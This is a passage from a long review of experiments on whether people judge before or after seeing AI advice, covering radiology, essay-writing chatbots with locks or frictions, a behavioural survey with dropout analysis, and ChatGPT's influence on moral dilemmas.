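Agudo and colleagues emphasise that 66% of people who had not yet seen the wrong advice judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This gap is large and statistically significant, but it mostly shows that wrong advice misleads people. A judge-first design would be worth having if people still did better than the other group after seeing the advice. After they saw it, the judge-first group's accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34%. At least 17 of the 49 people who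 had started with the right answer gave it up.

In the judge-first group, only 10 of 74 people agreed with the AI. Another 32 stayed with the seven witnesses, and 32 chose "medium", between the two. Counting only the people who accepted the AI's wrong answer would put overreliance at 14% and miss those who moved partway toward it.

The first experiment's groups were small enough that it could have missed a real benefit, so the second experiment was larger. It had 260 Spanish speakers from various countries and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three. The researchers also dropped the more ambiguous witness statements, and people gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses cleared the defendant, the judge-first group rated guilt at 18 on average before seeing the AI's wrong advice, while people who had already seen it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the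 averages were 80 and 71.

The groups were again similar after seeing the wrong advice. In the judge-first group, 31% gave the right answer in all three of these cases, compared with 30% in the other group, and 21% accepted the AI's view at least once, compared with 24%. The possible small benefit seen in the first experiment did not reappear.

The results for correct advice were mixed. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw the AI's correct assessments before judging got both of those cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. There was no significant difference in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues do not report how the judge-first group did on these cases after seeing the correct advice, so it is unclear whether they caught up.

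The participants were much less deferential than the officials in Catalonia seem to be. Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment went along with the AI's mistake. But laypeople reading one clear file may not show how an official with hundreds of cases would behave. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first and the AI offers a second opinion, but they want a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, to settle disagreements, because their participants did not reliably stick to a correct verdict.

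### Radiologists who kept to their own reading

Radiologists behaved differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red triangle beside any it rated 60% or higher.

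Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray. The other eight first recorded a full reading, then clicked a button to reveal the estimates and could revise their reading. A finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had previously labelled the image had reported it. The researchers chose images on which those experts disagreed most, so the right answers are less certain than in the meal-planning task.

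| | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Correct answers overall | 91% | 90% |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

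*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, where the right answers are most trustworthy.

The first row looks close because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one X-ray, and both the AI and the radiologists left those blank, so the second row is more informative. The red triangles also made it possible to check whether the AI influenced the radiologists. The AI's estimate for a finding rated at 59% is almost the same as for one rated at 60%, but only the second gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the 60% threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who read the image first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle affected both groups, but had much more effect when it was there from the start.

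That pull was weak for conditions that needed urgent care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of those that were flagged, and nearly all the difference between the groups came from less serious conditions. The radiologists may have been more careful with the dangerous findings, whatever was on the screen.

In the middle rows, people relied less on the AI. Radiologists who read the X-ray first did better where the AI was wrong and worse where it was right. Taken at face value, they gained 4 points on bad advice and lost 2 on good, so deciding first would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of findings, and radiologists who decided first did slightly worse overall, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In the meal-planning experiment, where the simulated AI made far more mistakes, the gains and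 losses roughly cancelled out.

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They made 70 changes in 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of the first readings that differed from the AI's. A rough calculation suggests they should have revised more often, because the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained. These radiologists' final answers differed from the AI's 11% of the time, and the AI was right more often overall (94% against 90%). Since exactly one side of a disagreement is right on a yes-or-no question, the AI must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the radiologists on about 3.5.

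Judging first can protect a person from bad advice, but its main danger is that it can also give her a position to defend against good advice. Fogliato and colleagues point to the extra work of reopening a case. A radiologist who has gone through 33 findings and made up her mind has to look again and reconsider, perhaps only to confirm what she had already written.

Deciding first also changed when radiologists said they would seek a second opinion from a colleague. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's assessment from the start wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who had read the X-ray first. For urgent conditions, the figures were 22% and 9%. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start seem to have treated a missing flag as a reason to double-check, which is a sensible way to use an AI that is usually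 right. The percentages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

Radiologists who recorded their own reading first also rated the AI lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 2.5 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and 3.2 for wanting to use such a tool at work, compared with 4.2. Yet the two groups took about the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image.

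With 11 people in one group and 8 in the other, a couple of stubborn radiologists could produce much of these results. The researchers set a loose threshold for significance, and the differences in usefulness and in willingness to use the tool would not pass the usual one. Riccardo Fogliato and other colleagues had run an earlier experiment in which laypeople predicted risk with or without giving a first answer, and they found no effect of order on accuracy or anchoring. The X-ray experiment is useful evidence because it tested experts on their own kind of work, but it needs to be repeated with more people.

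### When advice comes first and people move away from it

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found in five studies that people who saw another person's advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who made their own estimate and then revised it. This complicates the case for judging first, which assumes that people who see advice early stick to it.

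The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes an experiment in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for coming within three years of the truth. Half received advice before they saw the photograph. The rest guessed first, then saw the advice and could change their guess. Everyone thought the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible. People who saw the advice first started from it and adjusted up or down, which took them further from a good estimate than necessary. They were also less confident in the advice. In another study, people who saw the advice first were more likely to rate it unfavourably and to look for further clues.

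One explanation is that a first guess gives people something to check the advice against. Someone who guesses 42 and then hears 41 feels confirmed and stays near both numbers. Someone who hears 41 before forming a view has no reason to think it is better than 38 or 45, and may feel they should contribute something of their own.

Bad advice had the opposite effect. In an experiment with 1,232 people, some received extreme advice, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who saw it before guessing stayed close to it and guessed badly. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, because they resisted the extreme numbers and did not move away from the sensible ones. People were more accurate with advice in either order than with no advice.

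In both experiments, people who judged first tended to take advice that agreed with them and discount advice that didn't. Yet judging first brought Rader and colleagues' participants closer to good advice and kept the radiologists away from it. In the age task, the advice was a typical guess, so most people's own guesses were already near it. Discounting distant advice there mostly meant discounting absurd advice, whereas the radiologists were disagreeing with a machine that was usually right.

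The benefit of judging first depends on who is likely to be wrong when the person and the algorithm disagree. Advice helps most when a person's own guess is far off, but that is also when she is most likely to dismiss it. If she guesses that a 40-year-old man is 55 and is then told 41, the gap makes good advice look wrong.

Statistics gives a standard for how much a person should listen to advice. An average of several opinions has less random error than the separate opinions do (Yaniv et al., 2012). If two people are equally good at guessing ages and their errors are independent, the average of their guesses has a typical error about 30% smaller than either guess alone. Weighting the two guesses equally means a weight of advice of 0.5. Yaniv et al. argue that people who already hold an opinion don't weight the two equally, because their prior beliefs bias how they weigh what others tell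 them.

The gain from averaging also disappears if the person asking has influenced the adviser. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that thinking a question through before seeking advice makes this more likely, because people who have done so have their own view readily in mind and tend to mention it, and the adviser then starts from that view. An interface can record a user's first judgment without passing it to the adviser, but the adviser will still see it if she includes it in her question.

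### Summaries before or after the evidence

How firmly people hold an opinion when advice arrives may matter as much as whether they formed it beforehand. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with the AI summary above the customer reviews on Amazon. Their 278 American participants each considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

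Everyone rated each product three times on a five-point scale, first from its title, picture and description. One group then rated it again after reading the AI summary, and a third time after reading four customer reviews. The other group read the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited real summaries so that each product had a favourable and an unfavourable version covering the same points. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews could also be good or bad, so the two sources conflicted half the time.

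The summaries changed people's opinions much more when they came before the reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, a summary shifted people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points in the summary's direction when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Unfavourable summaries had the larger effect, about 1.5 points before the reviews and 0.6 after, perhaps partly because people had more room to lower a rating than to raise it. The customer reviews had about the same effect in either position, so the difference is not just due to people giving less weight to whatever they read second.

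No product in this experiment had a correct rating, which makes the task closer to a moral question than reading an X-ray is. The stakes were low, though, since participants were rating products like garbage bags for a friend.

People often didn't notice the AI summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews for only about 16% of the products, but it swayed them more than the reviews did in about 27% of cases. Designers who asked users whether the summary had swayed them would therefore underestimate its influence.

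Both groups in the experiment rated the product before they saw any summary, so it did not compare judge-first with advice-first designs. The group that read the summary first had based its ratings on the seller's description, and those ratings still moved by nearly a full point. The group whose ratings moved less had first read what four buyers said. If users have to give a rating before they have looked into the question, the first confident paragraph they read may easily change their minds.

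## Delaying a chatbot and requiring effort first

People can rate something in a second without thinking about it, so researchers have tried stronger measures, such as delaying a chatbot or making its help depend on work the user has already done. The experiment that best separates these two measures tested Engage-to-Unlock, an essay-writing design that Su and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Its users copied less from the chatbot, later checked AI-written text faster, and took about the same time overall. But people copied just as little when the chatbot opened on a timer, and neither group became clearly better at catching the AI's mistakes.

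### An essay with a locked chatbot

Su and colleagues recruited people in Britain, the United States, Canada, India and South Africa through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $30 for about an hour. Nearly all had a degree. The researchers dropped 47 people who failed an attention check, leaving 398. Each wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources that supported it and two that criticised it.

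The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had two modes. In its tutoring mode it guided writers without producing the essay, and in its generating mode it wrote text for them. The four groups differed in which modes they had and when:

- **No chatbot** (99 people).
- **Ordinary chatbot** (98 people). The generating mode was available from the start, and there was no tutoring mode.
- **Engage-to-Unlock** (107 people). The tutoring mode was available from the start. The generating mode opened once the draft contained a position and a supporting argument.
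- **Timed unlock** (94 people). The tutoring mode was available from the start. The generating mode opened on a schedule copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group.

Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same four sources, without a chatbot. Four of the passages either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support. Participants said whether each passage was sound and, if not, which kind of flaw it had. This task is the experiment's closest measure of overreliance. It shows how well people could check AI text after writing their essays, but not whether they had accepted bad suggestions while writing them.

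### What the lock changed

| Average per person | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Timed unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Minutes in total | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Messages to the chatbot | none | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching the chatbot's wording | none | 47% | 27% | 25% |

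People spent nearly five minutes longer writing and nearly five minutes less judging with Engage-to-Unlock than with the ordinary chatbot, and both differences were statistically significant. They also wrote more of the essay themselves. With Engage-to-Unlock, 47% of essays contained a run of eight or more words from the chatbot, compared with 71% in the ordinary group.

Users with the lock reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but Su and colleagues found no significant difference in frustration, time pressure, satisfaction with the essay or sense of ownership. The two groups also gave almost the same rating for how much the chatbot had disrupted their writing (3.17 and 3.09 out of 7). This is a better result than Buçinca and colleagues expected for forcing designs, although these users had a tutor to talk to while they waited.

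The gain in judging AI text is smaller than it first appears. Accuracy over all eight passages ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. The published percentages imply that people spotted about 49% of the flawed passages after using either the ordinary chatbot or Engage-to-Unlock. When they spotted a flaw, the Engage-to-Unlock group named its type correctly more often than the ordinary chatbot group (90% against 78%). Across all flawed passages, it spotted and correctly named 44% of the flaws, against 38% for the chatbot group, a difference that was not significant. Su and colleagues highlight that the Engage-to-Unlock group had the highest accuracy per minute, but that is mostly because its members were faster.

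Su and colleagues suggest that people who had to work out a position early understood the sources better and needed less time to check claims about them. Another possible explanation is that people were willing to spend only about 45 minutes on the whole session, so those who spent longer on the essay hurried through the rest. The timed-unlock group is evidence against this, since it spent as long on the essay and still took about three minutes longer to judge the passages. But Su and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups in the shift in time from judging to writing.

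Engage-to-Unlock essays also contained significantly fewer counterclaims, or objections to the writer's own position, than essays written with the ordinary chatbot. The unlocking rule may be partly responsible, since it requires only a position and a reason for it. The daughter in the care home case could unlock the chatbot's advice by writing that her father would lose his neighbours, without considering what happens if he falls again. The rule could easily be extended to require one argument against her position, though this would take her more effort.

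### Effort or just delay?

On several measures, requiring effort had no detectable effect beyond that of making people wait. The Engage-to-Unlock and timed-unlock groups spent about the same time on the essay, reported similar effort and copied similar amounts of the chatbot's text. Engage-to-Unlock users sent about two more messages and judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster, both significant differences. They were also better at naming the flaws they spotted (90% versus 84%), but this difference narrowly missed significance.

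The timer did not reproduce the other group's conditions. Of the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked on schedule, only 22 had by then written the position and argument that Engage-to-Unlock required, and 16 had written nothing. They also saw a copy of the matched person's progress ring, which could fill up while their own page was empty. The lack of writing supports Su and colleagues' objection that fixed delays make people wait without ensuring that they think. Even so, people in the timed group copied no more than the others.

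The comparison has other weaknesses. Su and colleagues randomly assigned people to the first three groups, then recruited the timed group separately because they needed the Engage-to-Unlock group's unlocking times to set its schedule. The timed group may therefore have differed from the others before anyone started writing. A software fault also stopped the timer at 20 minutes, so 14 people whose unlock was due later never received it. Another 12 submitted their essays before their unlock was due, and 8 had been matched with someone who never unlocked the generating mode. In all, 34 of the 94 people in the timed group never got the generating mode, compared with 9 of the 107 in the Engage-to-Unlock group.

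The largest problem is the comparison with the ordinary chatbot. Engage-to-Unlock users had a tutor from the start, which the ordinary group never had. The Engage-to-Unlock group sent about 81% of its messages to the tutor, or roughly six of the eight per person. Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the generating mode sent it a message. The benefits could therefore have come from the tutor, and the lock may have done little except steer people towards it. A group with both modes open from the start would have helped to separate the effects of the tutor and the lock.

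Because of the tutor, Engage-to-Unlock also isn't strictly a judge-first design. People could discuss the four-day week with the AI before writing down a position, and the tutor's questions may have influenced the position they took.

### Writers who think before using a model

Researchers studied delay before chatbots became common. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave their main finding in the title of a 2019 paper, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Su and colleagues cite it as evidence that slower responses can give people time to reflect. The ability to judge an algorithm's accuracy is more relevant to overreliance than essay quality is, because people who can tell when an algorithm is wrong know when to ignore it.

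*Timing Matters* (Peinuan Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared writers who came up with ideas alone before using a language model with writers who had the model from the start. According to Su and colleagues' summary, those who began alone produced more original ideas and felt more confident in their own creativity. The result is useful for questions with no right answer, since story ideas can't be marked as correct either. But originality is not obviously a virtue in a decision about a parent, where the conventional answer may be the best one.

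Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that the value of working on a task before using a language model depends on how much time people have. Participants wrote an essay that tested critical thinking, with access to a model early, throughout, only late or not at all. Some had enough time for the task and others had too little.

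When time was short, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With enough time, people who began alone did better, although Zhi and colleagues describe this only as a trend. Extra time improved essays greatly for people who began alone but only modestly for people who had the model from the start. One plausible explanation is that people who already have an answer on the screen don't use the extra time to think.

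Among people with enough time, those who received the model late also showed less myside bias (the tendency to find and favour arguments for one's own position) than those who never had it. Both groups made a similar number of arguments, but the late group's essays were more balanced. This seems to conflict with the shortage of counterclaims in the Engage-to-Unlock essays, but Zhi and colleagues compared late help with no help, while Su and colleagues compared it with immediate help. Together, the results suggest that a chatbot introduces objections that people would not have raised alone, and that some of this benefit may disappear if people get access to it late.

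For a designer, the time limits matter most. A delay withholds help at first, and people can make up for that only if they have time to think. A nurse with a minute to decide would be worse off. The daughter has weeks, so a delay makes sense for users like her, if results from essays hold for moral reasoning at all.

### Questions before accepting a plan

Ghosh and colleagues asked people questions about AI writing plans after the AI had done its work, not before. This did not clearly reduce overreliance, but the study's other results help explain how the questions affected people's thinking and what their drawbacks were.

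People rated how ready the plan and its draft were to use, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after answering their group's questions. The questions about assumptions were multiple choice, and for the what-if questions, people first picked the step they thought most important.

People given the questions about assumptions changed their ratings most often, and significantly more often than the control group, which only clicked a "Proceed" button between the two ratings. But the differences between the groups were no longer significant after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for variation between participants and tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that a changed rating is a poor sign of better judgment, because people can change from a right answer to a wrong one.

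Interviews with another 12 people showed how the questions might work. Some participants had skipped the plan and gone straight to the draft, then went back to the plan because of the questions. Several also reread the source material, which they had barely looked at before. One participant, who had started with only a vague impression of the draft, noticed when asked about assumptions that the plan depended on information nobody had supplied. Forcing designs are meant to produce these habits, but being watched by an interviewer may by itself make people more careful.

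The burden on participants was modest. They rated the questions about assumptions as requiring the least mental effort, significantly less than answering both sets. People generally looked at the assumptions behind more than one step, although the software required only one. In the online experiment, participants rated the two sets together as more helpful than either alone, and the ratings for the two single sets did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six of the 12 participants preferred the questions about assumptions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one, who said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process", preferred no questions. These ratings are weak evidence that people dislike the more protective questions.

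### Six small obstacles in a chat

The designs so far apply to a whole task. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested designs that add an obstacle to every exchange. Its 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with the designs below. They rated ownership, meaning how strongly they agreed that the writing felt like their own, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.7 when they wrote alone.

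| Design | What it required | Gain in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Answering questions, since the chatbot gave no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Writing at least 20 words, for a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Working with one sentence of reply at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlocking the reply again every 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
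| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys at once to see the reply | 1.00 |

All six designs increased workload and the time people took. People took 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and roughly twice that with Think Multiplier, the slowest design. Each design took longer on average than writing alone, so people might reasonably have given up on the chatbot. One participant did so when the reply kept locking, and wrote the paragraph without it.

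User Echo is the closest of the six to a judge-first design. It also raised frustration the least, by less than a third as much as Think Multiplier did. But it produced one of the smallest gains in ownership and was the only design that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. With the ordinary chatbot, people could later recall about 38% of their paragraph, compared with 88% when they had written it alone. Elenchus raised recall by 40 percentage points over the ordinary chatbot.

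Chen and Gero suggest that a first contribution did not keep people involved afterwards. One participant supplied some facts about space exploration, then asked the chatbot to turn them into a paragraph of the right length. The participant contributed the idea but left the writing to the chatbot. Only Elenchus and Less is More, the designs that prevented this, improved people's ability to recognise their own sentences among similar ones. User Echo may have had an effect on memory that the study, with 24 people, was too small to detect. What people valued may also matter, since in the interviews User Echo was the second most popular answer when Chen and Gero asked which design gave the strongest sense of ownership.

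This is a concern for judge-first designs, because recording a view before receiving a finished answer may do little to make someone examine that answer. User Echo also passed the user's draft to the chatbot, which commented and built on it, so its answer was no longer an independent opinion.

Participants also found ways around the rules. One met Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum by adding strings of single letters to an ordinary request. Another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. A word minimum is easy to implement but also easy to get around. The classifier in Engage-to-Unlock is harder to trick because it checks for an argument, but a determined user could write a careless one.

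Chen and Gero did not test whether people accepted false or poor suggestions. Feeling that an answer is your own and remembering it may be signs that you have thought about it, but you can also feel that a mistaken paragraph is your own and remember it well.

### When a required step drives people away

A required step also gives people a reason to leave. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, measured this in August 2025 in an online survey of British and American adults. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared four versions of the survey, which presented decisions where people often make known errors, followed by a moral dilemma. One group had no chatbot, and another could click to use one. A third group had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had the same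 requirement, but its chatbot was instructed to ask questions that prompted reflection and not to give answers.

| | No chatbot | Optional chatbot | Required message | Required message, reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who started | 1,301 | 1,285 | 1,301 | 1,221 |
| People who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |

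The survey took nearly two thirds longer when people had to send a message than when there was no chatbot. Part of the extra time was spent waiting, since each reply took one to ten seconds to appear. The median times probably understate the burden if the people who found the survey slowest left before finishing.

The two groups that had to send a message took the same time, but the share who finished was five percentage points lower with the reflective chatbot. With groups of this size, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Since time alone can't explain it, some people may have left because they wanted an answer and the chatbot asked them a question instead.

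Users could meet the message requirement without thinking, by typing "help" and reading the reply, so this was an advice-first design with a compulsory step. Its results depended on the quality of the advice. In one question, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available for free. Without a chatbot, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had already paid $300 (or £300) than if they had paid only $30 (or £30), although the money was gone either way. When people had to message the chatbot, the gap fell to 16 points, because the chatbot correctly pointed out that past spending shouldn't matter.

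The required message also reduced two other errors: judging a sensible choice of route by its unlucky outcome, and letting a random number pull an estimate towards it. But it made people more susceptible to a pricing trick in which a magazine offers a plainly inferior subscription to make an expensive one look attractive. BIT's own testing suggests this happened because the chatbot could spot the trick and then still recommend the expensive subscription as the most logical choice.

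The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of these errors. It had a clear effect only on the moral question, a hypothetical sacrificial dilemma in which harming one person would save five. People judged whether it was acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it would kill one person, or to push a large man off a bridge to stop the train. In the group with no chatbot, about 85% approved of switching and 14% of pushing. BIT's regression figures imply that approval of pushing rose to about 27% with the reflective chatbot, while approval of switching barely changed.

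BIT suggests that reflection made people notice how similar the two cases are and judge them more consistently. Consistency isn't obviously an improvement here. BIT also points out that many people see a moral difference between diverting a train and using a man's body to stop it, and the reflective chatbot may have weakened a distinction they had good reason to make.

Everyone then answered two new questions without a chatbot. These again tested the influence of the pricing trick and past spending. BIT found no significant differences between the groups, so there was no evidence that using a chatbot earlier had taught people to avoid these errors by themselves.

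### How drop-out can create a false result

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. If people then drop out of one group at a higher rate than another, the groups that finish may no longer be alike, and researchers may mistake that difference for an effect of the design.

Suppose 100 people answer the hotel question without a chatbot, and 50 of them make the mistake of staying because of what they have spent. Another 100 have to message a chatbot that changes nobody's answer. Thirty of them lose patience and leave, all of whom would have made the mistake. Of the 70 who remain, 20 (29%) make it. The error rate is 21 percentage points lower than in the first group only because those 30 people left.

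BIT checked its results with a method that Lee published in 2009. The method removes people from the group that lost fewer until both groups have kept the same share, then calculates the effect for the best and worst cases of who was removed. Here, that means removing 30 people from the group with no chatbot. If all 30 had made the mistake, 20 of the remaining 70 would have made it, the same as in the other group, so the chatbot would have had no effect. If none of the 30 had made the mistake, 50 of the remaining 70 (71%) would have, and the chatbot would seem to have reduced mistakes by 43 percentage points. The true effect of zero is at the edge of this range. The method assumes that the extra step never persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

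In BIT's trial, equalizing the finishing rates would mean removing about 26% of the people who finished without a chatbot to match the required-message group, and about 31% to match the reflective group. BIT concluded that, in the worst case, some of its results, including the one on the moral dilemma, could shrink substantially or reverse. The people who finished looked similar across groups in age, education, income and other traits BIT measured, which is reassuring. But BIT did not measure patience or interest in moral questions, which seem more likely to affect both whether people stay and how they answer.

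The same problem could affect smaller experiments. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to groups in rotation, which should have kept the groups nearly equal in size, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the group that answered questions about assumptions. That group showed the least overreliance, and if its less careful members were the ones who left, dropout would explain part of its advantage. The extra work doesn't seem to have caused the difference in numbers, since 59 people finished in the group that answered both sets of questions.

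Engage-to-Unlock shows less sign of dropout. Its three randomly assigned groups ended at similar sizes, and the locked group was the largest. But Su and colleagues selected their sample from 445 people who had all completed the session, so the data omit anyone who gave up while the chatbot was locked. Participants also earned thirty dollars for an hour, which gave them a good reason to put up with the lock that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

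Drop-out matters beyond its effect on a trial's statistics, because a design can't protect people who have stopped using it. In BIT's trial, the people who left were on average older, more likely to have a job and more likely to have a below-median income than those who finished. If the same people abandoned a slower chatbot in daily life, they would get the least protection from it and might take their questions to a faster one.

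## Moral dilemmas with advice before or after a decision

Experiments devoted to moral dilemmas have found that the influence of advice varied widely. In some, people read advice before answering, and the share who approved of killing one person to save five differed by 38 to 59 percentage points depending on what the advice recommended. In another, people decided first, and when the advice went against their decision, they reversed it about 15% of the time. Judging first may explain this difference, but the experiments also differed in almost every other way, and none randomly varied whether the advice came before or after the decision.

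### Advice before any judgment

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) reports three experiments in which 1,593 Americans received advice before making a decision. In one, 633 people imagined choosing between a friend they felt they owed something and a stranger who was the better candidate, for example when hiring. An adviser then told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or not. When the adviser was an algorithm, 34% chose the friend after hearing that this was acceptable, compared with 20% after hearing that it wasn't. With a human adviser, the figures were 43% and 23%. The two advisers' effects did not differ significantly.

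People also followed the algorithm when they knew nothing about where its advice came from. They even followed it when the researchers said it imitated convicted criminals, although they ignored the same advice from a convict.

The same researchers then tested ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma, a version of BIT's question about pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people. Participants read a transcript in which someone asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers had collected real answers from ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release. Some were for the sacrifice and some against, so they could show different participants opposite advice. In their 2023 paper, 63% of people thought it right to push the stranger after ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% after ChatGPT advised against it. When the researchers attributed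 the same advice to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

One possible explanation is that chatbots argue well. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Half read ChatGPT's recommendation with its supporting sentences, and the other half read only the recommendation.

| Share who thought it right to push the stranger | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Gap |
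|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference, though the gaps were slightly larger without them. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with reasons than without (3.95 versus 3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it.

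Krügel and colleagues think that people find a dilemma like this unpleasant, take any way out they are offered and justify it to themselves afterwards. Their evidence is from people who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when it included reasons). Perhaps they could not tell themselves that they had deferred to an authority, so they credited the argument instead. Another version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

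The experiment did not measure whether the advice relieved anyone. People in a five-minute online survey may also have taken the advice as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, which would produce the same pattern whether or not the advice came with reasons.

The experiment had no group without advice, so the figures do not show how far each kind of advice moved people. Most people reject pushing when they get no advice (about 14% approved in BIT's survey). If these participants were similar, nearly all the movement came from the advice to push.

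Krügel and colleagues also kept only people who, after giving their judgment, could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it left 681 people who had read advice to push and 588 who had read advice against it. If the software divided people evenly, chance would produce an imbalance that large only about once in 100 times, so failing the check probably depended on which advice people had read. If people who ignored the advice were also more likely to misremember it, dropping them made the gaps look wider than they were.

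### What a first answer can reveal

A gap of 43 points means that at least 43 in every 100 people would have answered differently if ChatGPT had given the opposite advice, but we can't tell which people they are. Someone who approved of pushing the stranger after reading the transcript has no earlier answer to compare with, and her approval feels like her own opinion. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a psychology dissertation from the University of Regensburg, reports that studies by Krügel and colleagues found that people systematically underestimate how much an algorithm's advice influences them.

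Recording a first judgment lets users, as well as researchers, see how the advice influenced them. The daughter who moved from 30 to 45 could see the change and ask herself why. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios before discussing some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, although they found it no more convincing than a control chatbot that changed nobody's ratings.

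A judge-first design could be useful even if it didn't reduce the AI's influence, because users could compare their answers from before and after the advice. An interface would have to show both answers together, since people may not remember their first answer exactly.

### Three studies of moral advice in Regensburg

Wolff ran four online studies in German, and most participants in the first were university students. Each study compared AI advice with human advice. The studies with a single adviser used the same wording under both labels, so any difference would come from the label alone.

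Study 1 had 1,168 participants and nine dilemmas, three of which involved no moral question. One group received no advice. The others read a few sentences of advice before each decision, recommending either the utilitarian option, which produces the best overall result, or the rule-based (deontological) option, which follows a moral rule such as the one against killing. The software randomized the direction of the advice for each dilemma. Wolff dropped one dilemma because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

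Only rule-based advice swayed participants. When the odds in Wolff's statistical model are converted into percentages, a typical person without advice chose the rule-based option in a typical dilemma about 42% of the time. Rule-based advice raised this to 56% if it came from an AI and 57% if it came from a human expert. With utilitarian advice, the figure was 42% for an AI and 44% for a human expert.

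Overall, people's answers matched the advice about 55% of the time. Someone who ignored randomly chosen advice would match it 50% of the time. A 55% match rate means that answers differed by only about 10 percentage points between the two kinds of advice, compared with 43 to 59 points in the 2025 footbridge experiment.

The weakness of utilitarian advice is hard to reconcile with the footbridge results, where most people approved of pushing a man to his death after reading a few sentences in favour of it. Wolff suggests that the reasons given with the utilitarian advice backfired by drawing attention to the harm. But when Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons from the advice to push, approval rose by only 3 points for the moral adviser and 7 for ChatGPT, and neither increase was significant. Reasons alone can't explain why advice had a large effect in one experiment and almost none in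 the other.

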